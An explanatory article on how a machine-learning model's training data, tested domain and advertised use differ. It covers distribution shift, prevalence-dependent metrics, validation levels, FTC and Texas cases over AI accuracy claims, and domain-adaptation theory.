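# When a Model's Training Distribution Differs from Its Advertised Domain of Use

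## Training data, advertised use and the claim that links them

A machine-learning model is a program that a developer fits to examples instead of writing rule by rule. The developer collects inputs, such as photographs or patient records, together with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs come close to those answers. People then run the model on new inputs whose answers they do not know. This procedure assumes that the new cases come from the same population as the training examples, an assumption that *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) calls crucial. Developers often sell or publish models for use beyond that population. Whether they can truthfully say that a model works for those wider uses depends on what they trained it on, what they tested it on and what they promise, and advertisements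 tend not to distinguish between these three things.

### Three domains

The *training distribution* is the population of examples, with their sources and conditions, from which the developer drew the training data. The *tested domain* consists of the kinds of input, people and conditions on which somebody measured the model's performance. The *advertised domain* consists of the uses, inputs and people for which a developer or seller says or implies the model works.

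Suppose a company sells a phone app that flags disease in a photograph of a leaf. The company trained its model on 20,000 pictures of tomato and pepper leaves that greenhouse staff had laid on a white board. It tested the app only on tomatoes, using pictures from the same greenhouse and pictures that hobby growers took outdoors. It advertises the app for any plant in any garden. A pepper leaf on a white board is inside the training distribution but outside the tested domain. A tomato leaf outdoors is inside the tested domain, though the training data include nothing quite like it. A garden rose is only in the advertised domain. Anyone who uses the app on that rose relies on a *generalization claim*, a statement that performance measured in one domain also holds in another.

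A company can make claims about a system's use outside its manual. Under the European Union's AI Act, a system's "intended purpose" includes what the provider says in promotional and sales materials (European Commission, *Article 3*). *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) also counts claims that an interface conveys. On that view, an upload button that accepts any photograph is a claim of sorts. The US Federal Trade Commission's complaint against Workado concerned a gap between a model's training and its advertised use. According to the Federal Register (2025), Workado advertised over 98 percent accuracy on all types of text for an AI-text detector whose model had allegedly learned to classify only academic content.

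### How the data can change

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution of the data the model is used on. Statisticians distinguish three simple cases by which part of the joint distribution of the input *x* and the right answer *y* changes and which part stays the same.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes, but the relation between input and answer, *p(y | x)*, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. What counts as a pedestrian hasn't changed, but the model wasn't trained on dark images. In a simulation by Dockès and colleagues, the patients in use were older than those in training. A flexible model kept working because it had captured the true relation, while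 a simple linear model did poorly. Giving more weight to the older patients in the training data helped the linear model. Reweighting can't help when the training data leaves out a group entirely, as in a study of heart failure that enrolled only men.

In *prior probability shift*, the frequency of the outcomes, *p(y)*, changes, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome, *p(x | y)*, stays the same. Influenza causes the same symptoms in July as in January, but far fewer people have it. This is the easiest shift to repair, because a developer who knows the new frequency can correct the model's probabilities with Bayes' rule, without retraining. If half the leaves in the leaf model's training data were diseased, the prior odds of disease were 1 to 1. In gardens where one leaf in twenty is diseased, they are 1 to 19. When the model gives a leaf an 80 percent chance of disease, or odds of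 4 to 1, the corrected odds in those gardens are 4 to 19, a probability of about 17 percent.

In *concept shift*, the relation *p(y | x)* itself changes. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of soft drink names, which differ across the United States, so the meaning of the same word depends on where the speaker lives. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness also change over time. When such a change is drastic, the textbook recommends collecting new labels and training again.

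How a developer gathers data often determines which kind of shift occurs. Dockès and colleagues simulate a model that predicts tumour volume from a scan made with a contrast agent. Discarding noisy scans changes the mix of images but not the relation between image and volume. However, if patients given a low dose of the agent are less likely to be included in the data, the model learns a wrong relation.

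Dive into Deep Learning describes a cruder, real case, in which a startup was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the startup took its healthy samples from university students. A model could have told the students from the patients almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption. Each of these is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not in the wider domain.

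### What the measures measure

Suppose the leaf company tries its app on 1,000 leaves from a plant clinic, where half the leaves are diseased, and then on 1,000 leaves from ordinary gardens, where one in twenty is diseased. The counts below come from a worked example for diagnostic tests in *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, with leaves in place of patients.

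| | Plant clinic (50% diseased) | Gardens (5% diseased) |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased and flagged (true positives) | 450 | 45 |
| Diseased and missed (false negatives) | 50 | 5 |
| Healthy but flagged (false positives) | 100 | 190 |
| Healthy and not flagged (true negatives) | 400 | 760 |
| **Sensitivity**: share of diseased leaves flagged | 90% | 90% |
| **Specificity**: share of healthy leaves not flagged | 80% | 80% |
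| **False positive rate**: share of healthy leaves flagged | 20% | 20% |
| **Accuracy**: share of all leaves judged correctly | 85% | 80.5% |
| **Positive predictive value**: share of flagged leaves that are diseased | 82% | 19% |
| **Negative predictive value**: share of unflagged leaves that are healthy | 89% | 99% |

Sensitivity and specificity are shares of leaves whose true state is already known. A gardener has only the app's warning, so the figure that matters is the positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are correct. It falls from 82 to 19 percent between the columns, although the app is the same. Healthy leaves are so common in gardens that wrongly flagging a fifth of them produces about four false warnings for every correct one.

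Accuracy also changes with prevalence (the share of cases with the condition), unless sensitivity and specificity are equal. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* defines it as sensitivity times prevalence plus specificity times one minus prevalence. A useless product can still have high accuracy. An app that called every garden leaf healthy would be 95 percent accurate, which is higher than the app in the table. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that this problem gets worse as the condition gets rarer.

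Sensitivity and specificity stay constant in the table because the arithmetic assumes a pure prior probability shift, in which diseased leaves are equally easy to recognise in both places. In practice, they are often easier to recognise in one place than in the other. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that errors cluster among borderline cases, so both measures depend on the *case mix*, the proportions of easy and hard, common and rare cases. They describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection that scores 97 percent on both measures when its evaluators compare patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, the same test has a sensitivity of 72 percent and a specificity of 92 percent. If one in ten of a family doctor's patients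 with such symptoms has the infection, a positive result would be right 78 percent of the time based on the clinic figures, but only 50 percent based on the population figures.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by 100 would leave it unchanged, even if the product then never raised a warning.

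### The parts of a complete claim

"Ninety percent accurate" is too incomplete a claim to check. A complete claim states the task, the population, the conditions, the measure, the decision threshold (the score at which the model raises a flag) and the date. For the leaf app, a complete claim that covers tomatoes but not roses might read: "In tests between June and August 2026, version 3 flagged 90 percent of diseased tomato leaves and 20 percent of healthy ones at a score of 0.5 or more. The leaves came from hobby growers' gardens in one county and were photographed outdoors in daylight."

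The threshold is important even though it appears in the small print. Van Calster and colleagues use as an example ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, applied to 894 women whose data were not used to train it. At a threshold of 10 percent, it flagged 414 of 434 cancers and 164 of 460 benign tumours, giving a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 64 percent. Clinicians from several countries considered thresholds from 5 to 40 percent reasonable, and raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. The model's AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, was 0.91. There were also 23 percent more cancers than the model's probabilities implied, an error that AUC does not measure.

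The date also matters because a model's predictions can become less accurate over time. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, and data from 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, the model predicted an average mortality of 5.6 percent, when the actual figure was 4.1 percent. By 2011, it predicted 7.6 percent, when the actual figure was 2.8 percent. Its AUC showed no steady decline, so a seller who quoted only that measure would have left out the growing overestimate of deaths.

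Fields also use different measures. Speech recognition developers, for example, report word error rate, the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. Providers of systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk will have to declare accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. For many other models, the natural place for this information is the model card, a short document published with a model that states its intended use, data, test results and limits.

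A provider cannot make the whole case for an advertised use alone, because its evidence of general capability does not show whether a customer's way of working preserves the test conditions. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* therefore assigns the case for local use to the customer, which seems fair as long as the provider has disclosed those conditions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) usefully asks whoever runs a study to state the population, task, setting and AI version for which a finding should hold, and what further evidence would be needed to extend it.

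### Ranking the tests behind a claim

The weakest meaningful test is the *held-out split*, in which the developer trains on part of the data and measures performance on a randomly chosen remainder. This is an *in-domain test*, and it catches overfitting, which happens when a flexible model memorises its training examples. It cannot catch distribution shift, because both parts come from the same source, so the blood-test startup would have passed easily. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object even to calling the two parts independent.

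A *cross-domain test* uses data from a source, genre, group or setting absent from training. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* states the usual principle that the more the test sample differs from the training sample, the stronger the test of generalization. A greater difference does make the test harder, but not necessarily more relevant to the advertised use. Botanical drawings, for example, would be a hard test for the leaf app, but one with little relevance to a gardener.

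*External validation* ranks higher because it tests a model closer to where it will be used. In medicine it means a test on patients from an institution that supplied no training data, although some writers also count later patients from the same hospital. Van Calster and colleagues reported in 2023 that, across 104 models for cardiovascular disease, the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 on outside patients. About a third of the fall arose because the outside patients were more alike, which makes them harder for any model to rank. The fall is less certain elsewhere. *Machine Learning for Clinical Outcome Prediction After Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement*, a meta-analysis of models for patients with a new heart valve, found a pooled AUC of 0.814 in internal tests and 0.754 in stronger ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the two figures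 come from different models.

Van Calster and colleagues call a model's success at one outside hospital "only a snapshot". A separate dataset may also have the same gaps as the training data. Dockès and colleagues note that if severely ill patients are hard to recruit, they will be scarce in every study.

A *prospective test in use* comes closest to the advertised domain. The developer fixes the model and its threshold, then records how it performs on cases as they arrive, with the real users and equipment. Even this evidence can become outdated if people change their behavior in response to the model. Dive into Deep Learning gives the hypothetical example of a lender whose model finds that borrowers in Oxford shoes repay and borrowers in sneakers default. Once the lender acts on this, applicants buy Oxfords, and footwear no longer predicts repayment.

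Far fewer published studies reach the higher levels of this ranking. Among 81 studies of AI for diagnosing rare diseases in children, *Machine Learning, Large Language Models, and Multimodal AI* counted 76 with internal validation, 21 with external validation and 12 with a prospective component. Kidney research looks worse, with 136 of the 169 studies in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reporting no clearly identifiable independent holdout or external test.

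### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Legal cases document what a seller promised and what proof it had at the time. They rarely include a new measurement of the model, and a settlement leaves the allegations unproven. Theoretical results show how much error a developer should expect if the training data and the new data are related in a specified way, but a developer cannot use a theorem to determine whether a particular product's customers meet that condition.

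Controlled experiments are the best evidence about causes, since a researcher who changes only the test data can attribute any drop in performance to that change. But users may encounter a different change from the one the researcher chose. With general-purpose models, it is hard to know what counts as new. If the developer does not disclose the training data, a good score on an apparently new task may reflect skill or earlier exposure to something very similar.

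Independent tests of detectors for AI-generated content can refute a broad advertised claim by finding one genre where the detector fails, but a good result supports the claim only for the texts, generators and product version tested. Studies of medical imaging and speech recognition come closer to actual use because they involve real hospitals and speakers, but their figures describe only those hospitals and speakers. Surveys of model cards and evaluation reports show how often developers disclose the training distribution and the tested domain. A missing entry shows only that the developer did not disclose the information, since the developer may have run the test without publishing the result, and the model may work well.

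## Legal cases over accuracy claims and training data

In the United States, a company needs evidence for a model's accuracy figure before advertising it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, challenges performance claims that are false or misleading, or that the seller lacked adequate evidence for when it made them. Lack of evidence is often easier to prove when a seller advertises a model beyond its tested domain, because the agency doesn't have to show that the model fails there.

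### Workado's detector

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale, sells tools for producing marketing copy. Its AI Content Detector colours each sentence red, orange or green depending on how much it reads like language model output. According to the FTC's *Complaint* against the company, Workado offered a free version from at least November 2022 and added a $49 monthly subscription in September 2023. It aimed the product mainly at advertisers, marketers, students and other writers, including people who wrote with AI and wanted to know whether their text looked AI-generated.

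On its website, Workado advertised its AI detector as 98.3 percent accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard and other generators. It also said the detector's training data included blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. It presented false alarms as a strength, saying the detector was good enough to flag human writing that sounded robotic.

Workado's product used a free model from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and Workado had not trained or adjusted it. Students in Norway had built the model, which they named RoBERTa-academic-detector, for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by human researchers and half by ChatGPT. The training data contained no blog posts or Wikipedia entries, and no text from GPT-4, Claude or Bard.

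The edit history of the Hugging Face page for andreas122001's *roberta-academic-detector* begins on May 7, 2023, but Workado's detector was already online about six months earlier. Workado must have used something else at first, so the FTC's description of the training data can apply only to the later period, which includes the October 2023 web pages that the agency attached as exhibits.

The students tested their model on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture of both, using data kept out of training. Workado took its figure from the academic test alone. On non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5 percent, and it detected only 53.2 percent of the AI-written texts. The evidence against Workado's claim was therefore already public, and it came from the same students Workado relied on to support the claim. The FTC alleged that Workado ran no tests of its own on the marketing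 copy and other plain-language text that its customers typically submitted.

A buyer could have missed the bad result. The students published twelve detectors, some trained on research abstracts, some on Wikipedia introductions and some on both. In their summary of the results, they stated what each type was trained on and labelled the academic detectors' scores "in-domain", but they did not list those detectors' non-academic scores beside them. Still, the label and the model's name were a fairly clear warning. Workado's statement about Wikipedia would have been true if it had chosen a detector trained on both kinds of text, but blogs and marketing copy would still have been outside both the training distribution and the tested domain.

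### What the 53 percent measures

The FTC wrote in its April 2025 announcement of the case that "independent testing" had found an "accuracy rate" of 53 percent on general-purpose content. In the complaint, however, 53.2 percent is only the model's sensitivity to AI-written text, and the testers were the model's own developers, though they were independent of Workado. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) is closer to the complaint because it applies the figure to AI-generated non-academic text.

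The students' published figures are enough to estimate how the model went wrong. On research abstracts, they reported a sensitivity of 99.7 percent and a precision (or positive predictive value) of 96.8 percent. If the test used 1,000 AI-written and 1,000 human-written abstracts, the model would flag 997 of the AI-written ones. Since these would make up 96.8 percent of all flags, there would be 1,030 flags, 33 of them on human writing. That gives an accuracy of 98.2 percent, the same as the students reported, so the assumption of equal halves seems right for the academic test.

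The same arithmetic works for the non-academic test if that test was also half AI-written and if both of the FTC's figures come from it. An accuracy of 74.5 percent means 1,490 correct answers out of 2,000. The model correctly flagged 532 AI texts, so the other 958 correct answers must be human texts it didn't flag. All the counts below, and the shares of flagged and unflagged texts for non-academic writing, are calculated this way and are not published results.

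| | Research abstracts | Non-academic text |
|---|---|---|
| AI text flagged | 997 | 532 |
| AI text missed | 3 | 468 |
| Human text flagged | 33 | 42 |
| Human text not flagged | 967 | 958 |
| **Accuracy** | 98.2% | 74.5% |
| **Sensitivity** | 99.7% | 53.2% |
| **False positive rate** | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| **Share of flagged texts that are AI-written** | 97% | 93% |
| **Share of unflagged texts that are human-written** | 99.7% | 67% |

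On these assumptions, the number of errors rises from 36 to 510 when the genre changes. Of the 474 additional errors, 465 are AI texts that the model missed, and only 9 are human texts that it wrongly flagged as AI.

This makes it misleading to say, as the director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection did, that the product "did no better than a coin toss". A coin toss would flag half of the AI text and half of the human text, whereas this model probably flagged about one human text in twenty-five. The FTC was more careful in its complaint, where it made the comparison for a user who wants to know whether their own AI-written copy would be detected. The comparison is fair for that user, because the model would miss nearly half of such copy.

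The estimate of false positives is uncertain. If only a quarter of the non-academic texts were AI-written, the same accuracy and sensitivity would imply a false positive rate of about 18 percent. The FTC also described 74.5 percent as the developers' best result, which suggests that they ran more than one such test, so the 53.2 percent may come from a different one.

The cause of the drop is also unclear. The students' other main dataset paired Wikipedia introductions with versions written by GPT-3, an older model than ChatGPT. If they used it for the non-academic test, the genre and the generator changed together, and either or both could have caused the drop. Neither the genre nor the generator would match Workado's advertised domain, which included marketing copy written with GPT-4 or Claude. The unit of text may have differed too, since the students classified whole abstracts while Workado's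 customers saw a verdict on each sentence.

The FTC alleged that the detector was "likely accurate around half the time" on non-academic AI text, which was itself a generalization from rather thin evidence. But the case didn't depend on that figure. The agency charged that the 98 percent claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated, and a test on research abstracts cannot substantiate a claim about other kinds of text.

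### The evidence a seller must have

The FTC finalized its order against Workado on August 21, 2025, by a 3-0 vote. Under the *Decision and Order*, the company may make a claim about how well its products detect AI-generated content only if the claim is not misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" for it. Workado must have and rely on this evidence when it first makes the claim and every time it repeats it.

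The definition requires that qualified people conducted and evaluated the work objectively, and that the profession generally accepts that work of this kind gives accurate and reliable results. Tests, analyses, research, studies and other evidence based on professional expertise can count, but the evidence must be scientific where experts in the field would consider that appropriate. There must also be enough evidence, and it must be good enough and recent enough by the field's standards. The company must weigh it against all the other relevant evidence, which Workado would have had difficulty doing in 2023, when the unfavourable results came from the same students as the favourable one.

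The standard sets no minimum accuracy. Under it, Workado could probably have advertised a detector that was 98 percent accurate at telling human research abstracts from ChatGPT's, at least while the test was recent. That claim would have been true, but very few marketers would have bought such a detector. A claim of 75 percent accuracy on "any text" would have been harder to defend, because the students had not tested anything close to the full range of texts and generators.

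The order is more specific about records. For any evidence that it relies on, Workado must keep:

- the test data, with documents on their sources and distribution
- documents on how the processing of the test data differed from that of the training data
- documents on any steps taken to keep the two sets from overlapping
- the reasoning for why the test data suit the product's expected uses

The last item nearly requires a written argument linking the tested domain to the advertised domain. The company must keep these documents and give them to the FTC on request, but it doesn't have to show them to customers.

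The FTC seems to have intended more disclosure at one stage. In its analysis for public comment, it described a duty to post a statement of the supporting evidence on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such provision, and neither did the proposed text, the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) of April, although a definition in both still refers to a provision on a "Public Statement". The FTC's published documents don't explain the mismatch.

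Two advocacy groups asked for stronger terms. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) argued that ordinary customers have no way to test an AI product and that Workado should have to submit its algorithms to independent testers. The Center for AI and Digital Policy made a similar request and also asked that Workado publish its tools' efficacy on its website. The FTC declined, replying that a company's evidence can include independent tests and that the order was already adequate. Workado must email its subscribers about the settlement and file compliance reports, but does not have to pay a fine or refund anyone. Most of the order's terms last 20 years.

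Sellers of other AI products therefore have limited guidance. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) advises that the standard for AI performance claims is still developing and will probably require information about both testing and training. Because the definition depends on what a profession accepts, it is clearer in fields with established methods. A company selling a diagnostic model can look to medicine's practice of external validation. The tests that experts generally accept for AI-text detectors are harder to identify, especially when new generators appear every few months.

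### IntelliVision and the number of faces

The FTC's factual allegations include Workado's statement about blogs and Wikipedia, but the only count in the complaint concerns accuracy. In an earlier case, the agency charged that a statement about training data was itself deceptive.

IntelliVision sold facial recognition software that other manufacturers built into home security systems and touch panels, which residents could unlock by scanning their faces. The FTC's *Complaint* against the company quotes a website promising "Zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces". The word "through" makes the training data the basis for a claim about performance, that the software must work equally well for everyone because the data were large and varied.

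The FTC disputed both parts of the claim. It alleged that IntelliVision had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and then generated multiple variants of those images. Ten variants of each person would make a million images, but still only 100,000 faces. Such variants can help a model recognize faces at different angles or in different lighting, but they cannot add people from a group that the original images left out.

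IntelliVision had submitted algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that tests facial recognition, in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The algorithms' error rates differed by sex and by region of birth. The company had told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market, but as of December 19, 2023, its algorithms were not among NIST's 100 best by false non-match rate, which is how often software fails to match two images of the same person.

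These results count against "zero bias" more directly than the small number of faces does. A model trained on 100,000 people could in principle perform equally well across groups, even if one trained on ten million did not. An accurate description of the training data helps a buyer guess where a model may fail, but it can't replace a test that reports each group separately. NIST also found that many vendors' algorithms produced more false matches for women than for men, and more for West African, East African, East Asian and American Indian faces than for Eastern European ones, so claiming zero bias was risky and required unusually good evidence.

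The complaint challenged a third claim, that IntelliVision's "anti-spoofing" technology ensured that nobody could fool the system with a photo or video. A single photo that fooled the system would disprove this claim, however well the technology worked on average. The FTC alleged that the company's tests were insufficient to support such an unqualified promise and had not compared demographic groups.

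The FTC finalized the settlement in January 2025 by a vote of 5-0. The proposed *Decision and Order* on IntelliVision requires "competent and reliable testing" of the technology for any claim about accuracy, bias or spoofing. This is narrower than the "evidence" required by the Workado order, which can include analyses and research as well as tests. IntelliVision must record the number and source of the test images, the number and source of the people in them, and any techniques used to modify the images. These records help distinguish variants of the same face from new faces. The list of forbidden misrepresentations covers accuracy, differences between groups and spoofing, but does not mention training data, even though the FTC had alleged that the claim about millions of faces was false.

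### Pieces Technologies and an undefined rate

State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their states' consumer protection laws. In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were using it. The dispute was over how often the software "hallucinated", or produced false or misleading statements.

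Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, which are the same number (Troutman Pepper, 2024). The Texas Attorney General announced that an investigation had found the company's accuracy claims deceptive. The settlement was worded more cautiously, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. It described the rate as "likely inaccurate" and stated that the claims "may have violated" Texas law.

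Nobody outside the company can interpret the advertised rate without knowing what counts as a severe error, who decides, and what the 100,000 units are. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company has produced more than 5.4 million inpatient summaries. If the units are summaries, the rate would allow about 54 severe errors among them. If the units are individual statements, and each summary contains 50, it would allow about 2,700.

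Verifying such a low rate also requires checking many summaries. If reviewers check *n* randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To support "less than 1 per 100,000", they would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

The settlement addresses the missing definition. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* describes a duty to disclose clearly, in all advertising, what the company's metrics mean. This disclosure lets customers read the definition for themselves, which the final Workado order does not. Kelley Drye adds that Pieces may instead have a third party substantiate its claims. The accounts of the case do not focus on the data Pieces used to train its software, so the case is a weaker precedent for claims about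 training data than for claims about measurement.

### What a settlement leaves unproven

The FTC can issue a complaint once it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law and considers a proceeding to be in the public interest. Workado and IntelliVision admitted only the facts needed to give the agency jurisdiction, and neither admitted nor denied the other allegations. Because both companies settled, no judge heard their side or decided whether the FTC had read the test results correctly. The 53 percent figure, for example, was never challenged in court, though a competent defence expert would have contested it.

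Pieces denied wrongdoing. It told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, that the Texas press release misrepresented the agreement, and that the state could rescind the agreement after as little as a year. In a statement reported by Healthcare Dive, the company said the agreement was not a financial settlement. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because settling costs less than winning, and outsiders can rarely tell which from the documents.

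The FTC attached dated captures of Workado's website to its complaint, and the students' model and its training data are public, so anyone can compare the advertisement with the source without relying on an admission. IntelliVision's customers cannot check the figure of 100,000 people in its training set, which comes from the FTC's allegations.

A final order has the force of law for the company's future conduct, and the FTC put the maximum civil penalty at $53,088 per violation when it announced the Workado case. The order does not bind Workado's competitors, who can only infer from it what the agency might demand of them. It also does not supply the missing figure for how well the finished product performs for customers. The FTC relied on the students' tests of the underlying model in one case and on NIST's tests of submitted algorithms in the other, and neither set of tests measured this.

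## What theory permits a developer to infer about untested data

A developer with no measurements from the advertised domain can infer a model's performance there from other tests only by assuming something about how the tested and advertised domains are related. This limit comes from learning theory, the branch of computer science that proves what a program can learn from examples. The developer cannot check the most important assumptions without labelled data from the advertised domain.

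### Two rules that no in-domain test can separate

Suppose the company behind the leaf app has only greenhouse pictures, all taken against a white board. Two rules fit these pictures equally well: dark spots mean disease, or dark spots mean disease on a white background and health on any other. The rules agree on every greenhouse picture and disagree on every garden picture. The held-out test pictures have the same white board, so both rules get the same score on them, and a million more greenhouse pictures wouldn't change that.

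Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) give a similar example in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. A network learns to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel of every training image happens to be red. Nothing in the data rules out a network that swaps its answers when that pixel is yellow. They compare this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. They don't expect practical systems to fail over one pixel, but they argue that this confidence comes from a belief about which rules the learning algorithm favours rather than from the data.

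More sophisticated testing of the observed data does not help. *Learning to Test* (2026) considers a system that will often meet conditions for which its developer has no data. Two systems can then behave identically in all the observed conditions, though only one is acceptable in use. Any test on the data is equally likely to reject either, so a test that wrongly rejects the acceptable system 5 percent of the time catches the unacceptable one only 5 percent of the time.

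Restricting the model to a few simple rules doesn't help in general either. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* that for any set of more than two candidate rules and a training set of any size, some division of an infinite set of inputs into training and test data makes generalization fail. They also discuss guarantees that a model trained on short inputs will handle longer ones, such as six-digit addition after training on five-digit addition. These guarantees don't cover changes other than length. They require the learner to recover the rule exactly, which is a strict standard, but they note that allowing some error does not by itself remove the difficulty.

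### A bound with a hidden term

The best-known positive result is by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It limits the error of a yes-or-no classifier on a *target* distribution, the data in use, when the labelled training data come from a different *source* distribution:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The *source error* is the share of wrong answers on the training distribution, which a held-out test estimates.

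The *divergence* measures how different the source and target inputs are for this type of model. Any two models that the developer's method could produce disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates across all such pairs. The developer can estimate the divergence without labels by training a second classifier to tell source pictures from target pictures. If the best such classifier misjudges 45 percent of each, half the divergence is 1 − 0.45 − 0.45, or 10 percentage points. Finding the best classifier usually takes too much computation, and a developer who settles for a worse one will underestimate the divergence.

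The last term, *λ*, is the lowest combined source and target error that a single model can achieve. It is small if the same rule predicts well on both source and target data.

Suppose the leaf app is wrong on 3 percent of greenhouse pictures, half the divergence is 10 points, and the best joint model is wrong on 1 percent of greenhouse pictures and 3 percent of garden pictures, so λ is 4 points. The bound is then 17 percent, and the proof is short enough to follow with these numbers:

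- In the greenhouse, the app and the joint model disagree on at most 4 percent of pictures, because one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree.
- In gardens, they disagree on at most 10 points more, or 14 percent.
- The joint model is wrong on 3 percent of garden pictures, so the app is wrong on at most 17 percent.

More training data from the same source can reduce the source error, but not the other two terms.

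The bound is often useless in practice. If a classifier can separate greenhouse from garden pictures with 2 percent errors on each, half the divergence is 96 points and the bound rises to 103 percent. The app may still work, because the bound is only an upper limit on its error. Aaronson and colleagues call a small divergence an "overly strong" condition that practical cases almost never meet. Even changing a single pixel, as in their example, can push the divergence to its maximum.

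λ is a bigger problem for a truthful claim. Calculating it requires the right answers for target cases, and Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, states that developers generally cannot estimate it without them. Nor can they assume that λ is small because the inputs look alike. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, show this with an example that works as follows. Number 2,000 positions on a line from 0 to 1,999. The training cases sit at the odd positions and are all healthy. The cases in use sit at the even positions and are all diseased. The model can only choose a cut-off, calling everything below it diseased and everything above it healthy. Any stretch of the line contains almost the same share of each set, so half the divergence is just 0.1 points, and the model can fit the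 training data perfectly. It is then wrong on at least 999 of the 1,000 cases in use.

This example even counts as covariate shift, because no position appears in both sets, so none changes its label. The same paper proves that a general guarantee requires both a small divergence and a small λ. If either is missing, every learning algorithm will, for some labelling of the target data, do no better than a coin toss at least half the time, however much labelled training data and unlabelled target data it has.

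### Reweighting the data to match the users

Importance weighting is the standard correction for covariate shift. The developer gives each example a weight equal to the share of such cases in use divided by their share in the data. The developer can apply the weights in training, to emphasize the inputs users will submit, or in testing, to estimate the error users will see. The table shows such an estimate for a leaf app that the company tested mostly in sunshine.

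| Lighting | Share of test pictures | Share of users' pictures | Weight | Error rate in the test | Contribution to users' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunshine | 80% | 30% | 0.375 | 5% | 1.5 points |
| Shade | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 15% | 7.5 points |
| Flash at night | 0% | 20% | undefined | unknown | 0 to 20 points |

The unweighted test error is 7 percent. After reweighting, pictures in sunshine and shade, which make up 80 percent of users' pictures, contribute 9 percentage points of error, a rate of about 11 percent on those pictures. The test had no flash pictures, which make up the other 20 percent, so the company can conclude only that the overall error is between 9 and 29 percent. Even this range assumes that pictures in sunshine and shade are as hard for users as they were in the test. If the company left out the flash pictures and reported 11 percent, it would also be assuming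 that they are no harder than the rest.

Weighting becomes unreliable well before a group disappears from the data. If only 10 of 1,000 test pictures had been in shade, each would have a weight of 50, and a single extra error among them would add 5 points to the estimate. Aaronson and colleagues prove a related result for training. If every sizeable group of cases is at least a tenth as common in the training data as in use, the usual guarantee still holds with a little over ten times as many examples. The theorem no longer applies if such a group is absent, which they say happens in most situations of practical interest.

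Reweighting can also make a model worse. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* shows this with a pair of examples, to which leaf ages are added here. The training leaves are spread evenly from 0 to 100 days old. Leaves aged 85 to 95 days are healthy and all the others are diseased. The model can only choose a cut-off age, calling younger leaves diseased and older ones healthy, so its best choice is 85 days, with an error of 5 percent. All the users' leaves are over 95 days old. If these are diseased, as in training, the ordinary model gets every one wrong, while a reweighted model moves its cut-off to 100 days and gets every one right. If they are healthy, the results are reversed. The developer would see the same data in both cases. The only reason to favour reweighting is the assumption that old leaves are the same everywhere, which the unlabelled pictures cannot confirm.

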